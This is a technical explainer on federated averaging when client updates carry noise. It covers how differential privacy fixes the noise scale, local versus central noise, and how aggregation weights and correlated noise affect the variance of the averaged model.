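# Noisy client updates in federated averaging: how noise scale affects accuracy and how weighting clients helps

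## Federated averaging and the noise that reaches it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it is, such as on phones, in hospitals or inside separate companies. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a server, which combines the copies and sends the combined model back out. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) introduced the approach and its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind.

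The update that reaches the server often differs from the one the client computed. A client may add random noise to protect its data. A radio link, a failing chip or a programming mistake can also corrupt the update. How much accuracy the final model loses depends on the size of the noise and on how much weight the server gives each client in the average.

### The algorithm

Suppose there are $K$ clients, and client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples. The model's parameters form a vector $\theta$ of $d$ numbers. Client $k$'s loss $F_k(\theta)$ is the model's average error on that client's examples, and training tries to minimise the data-weighted average $F(\theta)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}F_k(\theta)$. Round $t$ goes as follows.

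1. The server picks a random fraction $C$ of the clients and sends them the current global model $\theta^t$.
2. Each chosen client makes $E$ passes over its data in small batches of size $B$. After each batch it takes a gradient step, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla\ell(\theta)$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the batch and $\eta$ the learning rate. It ends up with its own model $\theta_k$.
3. The client uploads $\theta_k$.
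4. The server forms the new global model $\theta^{t+1}=\sum_k w_k\theta_k$, with $w_k$ proportional to $n_k$.

The aggregation weights $w_k$ must sum to one. When every client takes part, $w_k=n_k/n$. The 2017 pseudo-code is imprecise when only some clients are chosen, because it still sums over all $K$ clients and divides by all the data. An implementation should divide by the data of the clients that reported.

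If each client takes a single gradient step on its whole dataset, averaging the models gives the same result as averaging the gradients. McMahan and colleagues call this case FedSGD. Taking many local steps breaks the equivalence but saves much communication. On handwritten digits, with the data shuffled evenly among clients, FedAvg reached 99% test accuracy in 20 rounds, while FedSGD needed 626. When most clients held only two of the ten digits, the gain was smaller, with FedAvg needing 229 rounds and FedSGD 483.

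Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks doesn't always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the classifiers started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. The broadcast in step 1 gives the clients that common starting point every round.

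### The noise model

Instead of $\theta_k$, the server receives

$$\tilde\theta_k=\theta_k+\varepsilon_k,\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_k^2 I_d).$$

Each of the $d$ parameters gets an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the noise scale. The errors are redrawn independently each round and are independent between clients.

Research on privacy and research on faults both use this noise model. In *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification* (2023), each client has its own noise variance. *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning* (2024) gives all clients the same variance and calls the resulting algorithm Noisy-FedAvg. *Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) uses the same formula for a malfunctioning or hostile client.

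A small $\sigma_k$ can still produce a long noise vector, because the typical length of $\varepsilon_k$ is $\sigma_k\sqrt d$. The larger of the two digit networks in the 2017 experiments has 1,663,370 parameters, so noise of scale 0.01 has a length of about 12.9. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along any fixed direction, including that of the client's step, so nearly all of its length is perpendicular to that step.

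The Gaussian shape of the noise matters for privacy calculations but less for learning. Wei and Shen (2021), in *Federated Learning over Noisy Channels*, assume only that the noise has zero mean and a bounded variance, which may differ by client and round. Ma, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Safeguarding Privacy and Security in the Framework of Federated Learning*, tested Gaussian and Laplace noise on a convolutional network for digit recognition and found that accuracy depended mostly on the noise's power and little on its distribution.

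### Sending the model or sending the update

A client can upload its whole model or only the client update, $\Delta_k=\theta_k-\theta^t$. Suppose it adds the noise to the update. The server still has $\theta^t$, adds it back, and gets $\theta^t+\Delta_k+\varepsilon_k=\theta_k+\varepsilon_k$, which is what it would have received anyway. The averages agree too:

$$\theta^t+\sum_k w_k(\Delta_k+\varepsilon_k)=\sum_k w_k(\theta_k+\varepsilon_k).$$

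Averaging the clients' updates is equivalent to averaging their models only if the weights add up to one. If they add up to 0.9, averaging updates makes the step slightly too short, whereas averaging models shrinks the entire model by a tenth.

The equivalence also needs a server and a client that agree on the starting point. Wei and Shen point out that a server may delete $\theta^t$ after broadcasting it, for privacy, and then it has nothing to add the update to. Or the broadcast itself may be noisy, so that client $k$ starts from $\theta^t+e_k$. If the client sends the difference from what it received, the server reconstructs $\theta_k+\varepsilon_k-e_k$. That looks like an extra error, but $\theta_k$ has inherited $e_k$ from its starting point, and the subtraction removes that direct copy. What remains is the damage from computing gradients at a displaced model. (Noise on the broadcast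 does more harm than noise on the upload, according to the convergence analysis in *Improved Convergence Analysis and SNR Control Strategies for Federated Learning* (2023).)

In practice the more important exception is noise whose scale depends on what the client sends. Qu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Federated Learning to Communication Error?*, flipped random bits in the transmitted numbers. Flipping the leading bit of a number moves it by half the range the code covers, the next bit by a quarter, and so on, so the mean squared error per parameter is about a third of the bit error rate times the range squared. In their digit experiment with five clients, model weights spanned a range almost ten times as wide as that of the updates. Training tolerated a bit error rate of $10^{-1}$ when clients sent updates but only $10^{-3}$ when they sent weights, a hundredfold gap that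 is roughly the square of the ratio of the ranges.

### Why clients add noise on purpose

A client's updates can reveal its raw data even though the data never leaves the client. In the simplest leak, which McMahan and colleagues had already noted, a text model takes a plain list of words as input, and the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Recovering images takes more work. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a gradient inversion attack as one in which the attacker guesses the client's data, computes the gradient that the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one the client sent. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, solve for the data directly. Their attacker can recover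 between 94% and 100% of a batch of up to 128 ImageNet photographs by watching a single round of honest training, without tampering with the model.

That result is for FedSGD, where the upload is a single gradient. Attacks on FedAvg with several local steps also exist, as *DRAUN* (2025) recounts. *Practical Feasibility* tested three object detectors, and all of them resisted attack when the clients computed their updates in ordinary training mode. But a client cannot easily check whether its own model is safe, or will stay safe against future attacks, so a guarantee that holds against any attack has some value.

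Differential privacy is such a guarantee. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every set $A$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(D)\in A)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in A)+\delta.$$

Changing one person's data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its original value, plus a small allowance $\delta$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the noise vector $\varepsilon_k$; both notations are standard.) The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 1.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, about 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$, and above 22,000 at $\varepsilon=10$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Neighbours can also be defined as differing in a whole client's data, which gives a stronger guarantee.

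*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition of differential privacy as a limit on attackers. Someone trying to tell whether a given record was in the training data has a true-positive rate of at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$ and negligible $\delta$, an attacker with a 1% false-positive rate can therefore identify at most 2.7% of the training records. The guarantee still holds after any later processing that does not use the raw data, so a server can reweight or filter noisy updates without weakening privacy.

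Wei, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, apply differential privacy to FedAvg using the noise model above. Each client trains, limits the length of its parameter vector, adds Gaussian noise and uploads the noisy parameters. The limit comes first because the amount of noise required depends on how far one record could move the result, so Gaussian noise alone does not guarantee privacy. *Adaptive Federated Few-Shot Rare-Disease Diagnosis with Energy-Aware Secure Aggregation* (2025) adds the same noise term to client parameters, but presents it as a proxy for differential privacy that can be varied to explore how accuracy falls as noise increases.

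Some private versions of FedAvg add the noise at a different point. The one in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) adds it at every local gradient step. Each later step then starts from parameters that earlier noise has already changed, so the upload is no longer a model trained without noise plus an independent error.

### Noise from channels, hardware and code

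Analogue radio is the unintended noise source closest to the Gaussian model. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Azimi-Abarghouyi, Fischione and Huang, 2025) surveys systems in which all clients transmit at once and their signals add up in the air. The receiver adds its own Gaussian noise to the sum, so the noise belongs to no particular client, and the server has no separate updates to reweight. A client with a weak channel can still raise the noise for everybody. *Over-the-Air Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Mobile Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that one well-known scheme scales the clients' signals down to suit the weakest channel, and the server then has to amplify what it receives, including the receiver noise.

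Rounding adds milder noise. If a client rounds its parameters to a grid of spacing $q$ to save bandwidth, each parameter has an error of at most $q/2$, and the variance is about $q^2/12$ when the values fall evenly between grid points. The errors are uniform rather than Gaussian, and they depend on the parameter values.

Hardware faults fit the model badly, because their errors vary too much in size and timing for a single $\sigma_k$ to describe well. Radiation, shrinking transistors and low voltages can flip bits, and *PHOENIX* (2026) lists the possible outcomes as no effect, silently wrong numbers, or a crash. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the same language model on each of 15 data-centre machines that had failed checks for such faults and on a healthy machine paired with it. The error over a whole gradient was small, at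 most 5% of the true gradient's length, but single values could be far more wrong. On one machine, in the worst step, the wrong entries of one computation were off by a factor of nearly ten trillion on average. Errors also came in bursts, with long error-free stretches between them. Phones may fail differently from these data-centre machines.

Coding mistakes can also change the noise scale. In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, the one-dimensional function `random.normal` takes a standard deviation, according to a tutorial hosted by Saylor Academy. The multivariate version takes a covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds variances, according to NumPy's documentation. If the intended standard deviation is 0.1, passing the variance, 0.01, to the first function makes the noise ten times too small, and passing 0.1 as the variance to the second makes it about three times too large. At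 $\sigma=1$ these mistakes have no effect, and above 1 the first makes the noise too large and the second makes it too small. Anyone comparing published accuracy figures at "noise 0.1" should check whether the number is a standard deviation or a variance.

Bugs in privacy code can make the added noise too small. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) traces a false privacy claim to an implementation that wrongly divided the sensitivity, the bound on one record's influence, by the batch size. With the correct noise, the model was much less useful. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) describes a frequent error that understates the sensitivity by a factor of two. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations, though not all of them involved the noise scale. Bugs that add too little noise are easy to miss because they make the model more accurate.

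### Noisy data is a different problem

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, groups distorted updates, noisy input features and wrong labels under the heading "noisy model updates". It also raises the possibility that FedAvg is inherently robust to small amounts of such noise. The grouping makes sense from the server's side because all three corrupt the updates it receives, though in different ways.

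Wrong labels change the loss $F_k$, so the client minimises the wrong function and $\theta_k$ moves towards the wrong parameters in every round. Several clients with the same bad camera may all err in the same direction, in which case averaging over them does not help. Parameter noise, by contrast, enters after training and has mean zero, so the expected upload is still the right $\theta_k$.

Experiments on noisy data therefore provide little information about $\sigma_k$, even when the noise is Gaussian. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026), for example, corrupts 30% of clients, either by replacing half or more of their labels or by adding noise of standard deviation 1 to their inputs. Li, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data*, gave 15 of 20 clients distorted images. With the data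 spread evenly, FedAvg's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 78.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 53.3% to 24.3% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. In *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), Gaussian noise on dental X-rays even improved the results of federated, centralised and purely local training, apparently by acting as data augmentation, which varies training images so that a model generalises better.

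Remedies for bad data do not necessarily work for noisy updates either. Li and colleagues identify clients with bad data by the size of their gradients during the first round of local training. A client that trains on clean data and adds noise just before uploading would pass that test.

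## How a privacy requirement fixes the noise scale

A client that adds noise for privacy must set the noise scale σ according to the privacy parameters ε and δ, the limit on the length of an update, and the number of rounds. The scale also depends on whether the guarantee protects one training record or everything a client holds, and on whether the clients or the server add the noise.

### Choosing ε and δ

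There is no agreed value for ε. The closest thing to official advice is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) summarises the NIST figures as loose starting points. An ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection, and values below 1 are considered reasonable. Many deployments have used values between 1 and 20, though the higher values do not always protect people in practice. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) gave a range from 0.001 to 20, and five of them preferred 4 or less.

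If an observer starts with even odds that a client took part in training, seeing the trained model can raise that probability to at most $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, ignoring δ. This bound is 62% at ε = 0.5, 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. A real attacker may fall far short of the bound, but at ε = 8 it guarantees very little privacy.

The choice of δ is less contentious. Near and Darais (2023), in the draft of the NIST guidelines, explain that a procedure that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's data in full can satisfy the definition once δ exceeds $1/n$. δ therefore has to be far smaller than $1/n$, and they consider $10^{-5}$ reasonable in most cases.

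### One record or a whole client

The same ε gives a weaker guarantee under record-level privacy, where neighbouring datasets differ in one training example, than under client-level privacy, where they differ in all of one client's data.

If each client is one person's phone, record-level privacy can be weak. Near and Darais imagine a customer who bought 610 of the 632 spiced lattes a café sold in a month. Record-level privacy hides any single purchase, but an observer may still work out whether the customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. Typed text has the same problem, because one user can contribute thousands of words and may type a password several times. If the clients are hospitals, record-level privacy may be enough to protect patients if each has only one record.

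A record-level guarantee implies only a weak client-level one. With δ = 0, a client holding $k$ records gets a guarantee of $k\varepsilon$, so ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 1,000 for a client with a thousand records. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) judged this route impractical and bounded each client's total influence directly.

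Comparing values of ε makes little sense without checking what each one protects. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) tabulates dozens of federated experiments with ε from 0.01 to 1,000, some at record level and some at client level.

### Clipping and sensitivity

The noise has to cover the sensitivity, the largest change that the protected data can make to the output. A neural network's update has no natural maximum length, so the client imposes one by clipping:

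$$\Delta_k\leftarrow\Delta_k\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right).$$

Clipping shrinks any update longer than the clipping norm $S$ to length $S$, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. Adding or removing one client then changes the sum of the updates by at most $S$, whatever data that client holds, so the sum has client-level sensitivity $S$.

A small $S$ distorts many updates, and a large $S$ requires more noise. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, set $S$ each round to the median length of the unclipped updates. They computed the median without noise, which they admitted is, strictly speaking, a privacy violation. Adaptive clipping methods can avoid this by estimating the lengths privately. McMahan and colleagues tuned $S$ instead, and found that values between 10 and 20 had little or no effect on how fast their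 model learned.

Record-level sensitivity is harder to establish for a finished model. In their private version of FedAvg, Wei and colleagues clip the parameters to length $C$ and give the sensitivity as $2C/n_k$ for a client with $n_k$ records. They divide by $n_k$ because they treat the trained model as the average of $n_k$ models, each fitted to one record. That works for estimating a mean, but not in general for a neural network, where one record can alter the course of training. Clipping the parameters guarantees only a sensitivity of $2C$, so noise calibrated to $2C/n_k$ may be far too small for the stated ε.

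### The Gaussian mechanism

For a single release with sensitivity $S$, Gaussian noise on every parameter gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy if its scale is

$$\sigma=\frac{S\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},\qquad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

This follows from comparing the outputs with and without one client. They follow two Gaussian distributions of the same width, with centres at most $S$ apart. An observer who sees the output can calculate how much more likely it is under one distribution than under the other, and the logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss. When the centres are exactly $S$ apart, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean $1/(2z^2)$ and standard deviation $1/z$, where $z=\sigma/S$ is the noise multiplier.

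The guarantee holds if the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. A normal variable exceeds its mean by $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ standard deviations with probability below δ. When ε is small, the mean hardly matters, so we need $\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}/z$. Solving for $z$ gives the formula except for the constant 1.25.

Solving for δ instead gives $\delta=\frac54 e^{-(z\varepsilon)^2/2}$. Geyer and colleagues mistakenly print 4/5 in place of 5/4.

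The formula is sufficient but not tight. The exact relation is

$$\delta=\Phi\!\left(\frac1{2z}-\varepsilon z\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac1{2z}-\varepsilon z\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A computer can solve it for $z$ at any ε. The standard proof of the simpler formula covers only ε below 1. At δ = $10^{-5}$ the simpler formula happens to stay on the safe side until ε is a little above 8, after which it gives too little noise.

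For one round with $S=1$, $ε=0.5$ and $δ=10^{-5}$, the square root is about 4.84, so σ is about 9.7. (The exact relation would allow about 7.0.) With a million parameters, the noise vector has a typical length of $9.7\times\sqrt{10^6}$, or about 9,700, while the update has a length of at most 1. Even along the update's own direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7, so a server could learn little from one such upload.

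### Central and local noise

The average over many clients is more useful, and how much more depends on who adds the noise. Suppose $K$ clients have equal weight. With central noise, the server receives the clipped updates, adds them up and adds noise of scale σ once. Dividing by $K$ leaves noise of scale $\sigma/K$ on each parameter of the average. With local noise, every client adds its own noise of scale σ before uploading. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum carries noise of variance $K\sigma^2$ and the average carries noise of scale

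$$\frac{\sqrt{K\sigma^2}}{K}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt K}.$$

When each of the $K$ clients adds its own noise, the noise in the average is $\sqrt K$ times as large as when the server adds noise once to the sum. The sum has sensitivity $S$ however many clients contribute, so adding noise once is enough to hide any one client from people who see only the result. The extra noise in the local case protects the clients from the server, which sees each update separately.

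(Geyer and colleagues write the variance of centrally added noise in the average as $S^2z^2/m$ for $m$ participating clients. Their own algorithm divides the noise by $m$, so the variance should be $S^2z^2/m^2$. Read literally, the printed version hides the entire advantage of central noise.)

The comparison understates how much local noise is needed. The server receives an upload from the client either way, and the client usually wants to hide which update it sent. Two updates of length $S$ can be $2S$ apart if they point in opposite directions, so hiding the difference between any two updates takes twice the noise. Noise of σ = 9.7 only hides the difference between the client's update and an update of zero. For 1,000 clients and a million parameters, the example works out as follows.

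| Who adds the noise | Sensitivity | σ of each dose | Noise per parameter of the average | Length of the noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server, once | 1 | 9.7 | 0.0097 | 9.7 |
| Every client, hiding its update against zero | 1 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 306 |
| Every client, hiding any update against any other | 2 | 19.4 | 0.61 | 613 |

Central noise also doubles if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one client with another instead of removing one, and the gap is then $\sqrt K$ again.

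The average update has a length of at most 1, so the noise is longer in all three rows. Reducing the noise to length 1 takes about 9,700 clients with central noise and about 94 million with local noise at sensitivity 1. Training can still make progress with fewer clients because most of the noise is perpendicular to the update. Along the update's direction, central noise in this example has a standard deviation of 0.0097, about 1% of the average update's maximum length, compared with 31% for local noise at sensitivity 1.

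A trusted server is a strong assumption, since many clients add noise because they don't trust the server. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum of the updates, can close most of the gap without a trusted server.

### Repeated rounds

An observer who sees the model after every round can combine information from all of them. The simplest way to account for this is to add the ε values. A total of 0.5 over 100 rounds allows 0.005 per round, which raises σ from 9.7 to about 970 because σ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Wei and colleagues use this rule, with σ proportional to the number of times an eavesdropper may see a client's upload. The δ values also add up, and splitting $10^{-5}$ over the 100 rounds raises σ further, to about 1,140.

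Adding up the privacy loss bounds for each round overestimates the total loss because it assumes the worst case in every round. The actual losses vary randomly, so low losses in some rounds tend to offset high losses in others.

For Gaussian noise the saving has a short derivation. Stack the noisy outputs of $T$ rounds into one long vector with $Td$ entries. One client can move each round's block by at most $S$, so by Pythagoras it can move the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{T S^2}=S\sqrt T$. The noise on the long vector is still independent with scale σ. So $T$ rounds reveal no more than a single release with sensitivity $S\sqrt T$, and the required scale is

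$$\sigma=\frac{S\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 100 rounds, σ is about 97, a tenth of the value given by simple addition. In real training, each round starts from a model that depends on the previous outputs, but the result still holds because the bound $S$ applies whatever those outputs were.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a newer variant of the definition, measures privacy by a number ρ that adds up over successive rounds. One Gaussian release has a ρ of $S^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so keeping the total over $T$ rounds at a fixed ρ requires $\sigma=S\sqrt{T/(2\rho)}$. A standard conversion from ρ to ε at a given δ is $\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$. According to *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022), Google's first launch of a language model with a formal user-level guarantee had ρ = 0.81, which converts to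 an ε of about 6.9 at δ = $10^{-5}$.

The square-root rule assumes that the client takes part in every round. If the server picks clients at random and keeps its choices secret, an observer can't tell whether a given client contributed to a given round, and the privacy loss per round is much smaller. McMahan and colleagues calculated bounds on ε for a noise multiplier of 1 and a million clients, with δ at about $2.5\times10^{-7}$. Without random selection, the exact formula gives an ε of about 5.2 for one round. With an average of 1,000 clients chosen per round, ε is at most 1.17 after one round, 1.28 after a thousand and 8.13 after a million. With 10,000 chosen per round, the bounds for the same numbers of rounds are 1.73, 3.06 and 187.

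Sampling clients at random does not strengthen the privacy that local noise gives against the server, because the server can see which clients upload. In this case, $T$ is the number of rounds in which the given client takes part.

### DP-FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues combined these pieces in DP-FedAvg, a client-level private version of federated averaging with central noise. In each round the server selects every client independently with probability $q$. Each selected client trains as usual, clips its update to $S$ and sends it. The server then computes

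$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\frac{\sum_{k\in\mathcal C}w_k\Delta_k}{qW}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I_d),\qquad \sigma=\frac{zS}{qW},$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the set of selected clients. Here $w_k$ is a client's weight before normalisation. It grows with the size of the client's dataset up to a cap of 1, and $W$ is the total over all clients, so $qW$ is the expected weight in a round.

Ordinary FedAvg divides by the total weight of the clients that took part in the round. An extra client then changes both the numerator and the denominator, which doubles the bound on the sensitivity. A fixed denominator avoids this doubling. The weights then add up to one only on average, though McMahan and colleagues saw no significant effect on training.

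They tested the method on next-word prediction with posts by 763,430 Reddit users, using a network of 1.35 million parameters. With $S=20$ and an expected 100 users per round, one user can move the average by 0.2. A noise multiplier of 1 therefore means σ = 0.2, which destroyed the model's accuracy. With $S=15$ and the same multiplier, σ falls to 0.012 with 1,250 users per round and to 0.003 with 5,000. At σ = 0.003, the model reached 17.49% accuracy after 5,000 rounds with ε = 4.6 and δ = $10^{-9}$, compared with 17.62% without clipping or noise. If each user had added noise locally with the same multiplier, the noise in the average over 5,000 users would have had a scale of about 0.21, roughly the level that destroyed accuracy.

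The private model needed about 60 times as much computation as the ordinary one, mainly because each round involved 50 times as many users. The accuracy figures are estimates, because McMahan and colleagues trained with 100 users per round and the noise that a larger group would have required. They had first checked in one case that 100 and 1,250 users gave almost identical learning curves.

Geyer and colleagues, working independently on a similar method, fixed ε at 8 and stopped training when the accumulated δ reached a threshold, which was stricter for larger groups of clients. Most clients held handwritten digits of only two kinds. With 100 clients, training stopped after 11 rounds and reached 78% accuracy. With 1,000 clients it ran for 54 rounds and reached 92%, and with 10,000 clients it ran for 412 rounds and reached 96%. Non-private training with 100 clients reached 97%. The larger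 groups held repeated copies of the same images, so their accuracy was higher because the privacy requirement limited training less, not because they had new data.

### Noise added at every gradient step

DP-FedAvg adds noise to finished updates. A client that needs record-level privacy from an untrusted server more often adds noise during local training, where it can clip each example's gradient to limit each record's influence. The uploaded update then contains noise accumulated over many steps, and the scale of that noise depends on how the client trains.

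Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, work this out. At each step the client clips the gradient of every example in a batch of size $B$ to length $c$, adds them up, adds Gaussian noise of scale $cz$ and divides by $B$. Each parameter of the batch gradient therefore gets noise of scale $cz/B$. Summed over all $d$ parameters, the variance of the noisy gradient is

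$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde g_k)\approx\frac{d\,c^2z^2}{B^2}.$$

The approximation drops the ordinary variation between batches, which is small by comparison when $d$ is large. The client then takes $E\lceil n_k/B\rceil$ steps with learning rate η, where $E$ is the number of passes over its $n_k$ examples. Adding up the steps gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\Delta_k)=E\left\lceil\frac{n_k}{B}\right\rceil\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde g_k)\approx E\left\lceil\frac{n_k}{B}\right\rceil\frac{\eta^2\,d\,c^2z^2}{B^2}.$$

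This is a total over all parameters. The noise scale per parameter, the $\sigma_k$ of the noise model, is the square root of the total divided by $d$:

$$\sigma_k\approx\frac{\eta\,c\,z}{B}\sqrt{E\lceil n_k/B\rceil}.$$

The formula includes the added noise but not how early noise changes later gradients, so it is approximate for a real network.

The privacy parameters affect the noise only through $z$, which also depends on the fraction of the data in each batch and on the total number of steps. Batch size has the strongest effect. The variance of the noise in each gradient is proportional to $1/B^2$ and the number of steps to $1/B$, so for a fixed $z$ the variance of the noise in the update falls with the cube of $B$. Malekmohammadi and colleagues plot the case of a client with 2,400 examples, one local pass, a learning rate of 0.01, $c=3$ and 28,939 parameters. With batches of 24, the client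 takes 100 steps and the noise in its update has length about $2.1z$. With batches of 240, it takes 10 steps and the length is about $0.07z$, roughly 32 times smaller.

The real gain is smaller because larger batches give each record more chances to take part in a step, so the client needs a larger $z$ for the same ε. But $z$ grows more slowly than the batch size. Halving ε roughly doubles $z$, so a client that halves its ε and uses batches ten times as large needs a $z$ less than 20 times as large and still uploads less noise than before.

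Doubling the learning rate doubles the noise but also roughly doubles the useful part of the update. Adding parameters raises the total variance without changing $\sigma_k$ at a given $z$, and the parameter count can't explain differences between clients that train the same model.

A server that knows only each client's ε can badly misjudge which uploads are noisy. When Malekmohammadi and colleagues drew ε and batch size at random for 20 clients, 14 had much less noise than the other six. They therefore have the server estimate each client's noise from the updates, which also removes a client's incentive to misreport its ε.

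## What one round of averaging does to the noise, and which weights minimise it

Averaging cancels part of the clients' noise, because independent errors rarely all point the same way. The remaining noise depends on both the noise scales and the aggregation weights, so if the scales are known, the server can set the weights to minimise it.

### The variance of the average

With aggregation weights $w_k$, the server's new model is

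$$\sum_k w_k\tilde\theta_k=\sum_k w_k\theta_k+\sum_k w_k\varepsilon_k.$$

The first sum on the right is the model that noiseless clients would have produced, and the second is the remaining noise. Multiplying a random number by $w_k$ multiplies its variance by $w_k^2$, and the variances of independent numbers add up. Each parameter of the average therefore has Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance

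$$\bar\sigma^2=\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2.$$

Take ten clients with equally large datasets, all of which should add noise of standard deviation 0.01. If they do, $\bar\sigma^2$ is $10\times0.1^2\times0.01^2=10^{-5}$, and $\bar\sigma$ is about 0.0032. Now suppose one client passes 0.01 as a variance by mistake, so that its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times too large. With equal weights,

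$$\bar\sigma^2=\frac{9\times0.01^2+0.1^2}{10^2}=1.09\times10^{-4}.$$

$\bar\sigma$ is now 0.0104, so the average of ten models is slightly noisier than the upload of a single correct client. The faulty client has a tenth of the weight but causes 92% of the variance.

*Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya, 2025) uses the same weighted sum to measure how much privacy noise harms the model. An unweighted sum of the $\sigma_k^2$ would be misleading, because noise from a client with little weight does little damage. In the paper's setting, clients report to regional servers that pass on only regional totals, so each client's update is hidden by its neighbours' noise as well as its own. Clients in large regions can therefore add less noise. In the most uneven arrangement tested, this cut $\bar\sigma^2$ by 79% while keeping the same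 privacy guarantee for the least protected client, and accuracy on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 rose from 69.5% to 84.3%.

### The effective number of clients

If every client has the same noise scale σ, the variance is $\sigma^2\sum_k w_k^2$, or $\sigma^2/K$ with equal weights of $1/K$. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) checked this rule by training the same model with and without privacy noise. The extra loss at the end of training was inversely proportional to the number of clients per round.

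FedAvg weights clients by dataset size, so the weights are seldom equal. The noise in the average is then what $K_{\text{eff}}$ equally weighted clients would leave, where

$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac1{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

This effective number of clients equals $K$ when the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. In *FIVA*, Ukaye, Saeed and Nandakumar (2025) trained a model to outline organs in CT scans, with five datasets of 1,139, 1,000, 131, 30 and 30 scans as the clients. When these clients are weighted by size, their effective number is about 2.3. Rangwala and colleagues list the sizes of six clinical sites in a public medical benchmark, which range from 351 to 9,930 images. Weighting these sites by size gives an effective number of about 2.9, so noise of scale 0.01 at each site produces noise of scale 0.0059 in the average, compared with 0.0041 under equal weights.

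One large client can limit how much the others reduce the noise. If it holds half the data, its term in the sum is already 0.25, so the effective number of clients stays below four however many clients share the other half.

### Noise that clients share

The variances add up only if the errors are independent. Developers often fix the seed of a random number generator to make an experiment repeatable. If the clients run that code, they may all draw the same noise vector $\varepsilon$. Then $\sum_k w_k\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, and averaging removes none of the noise. The ten correct clients would leave noise of scale 0.01 instead of 0.0032, and the scale would still be 0.01 with ten thousand clients. Sharing the noise also weakens privacy, because subtracting one upload from another gives the exact difference between the two clients' models.

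If only three of the ten clients share a seed, they act like one client with a weight of 0.3. The sum of squared weights is $0.3^2+7\times0.1^2=0.16$, so the ten clients count as 6.25 independent ones.

Weaker correlation matters as well. If the errors of any two clients have correlation ρ, equal weights give

$$\bar\sigma^2=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance in the ten-client example, from $1.0\times10^{-5}$ to $1.9\times10^{-5}$. As $K$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2 = 10^{-5}$, so even an unlimited number of these correlated clients would do no better than ten independent ones.

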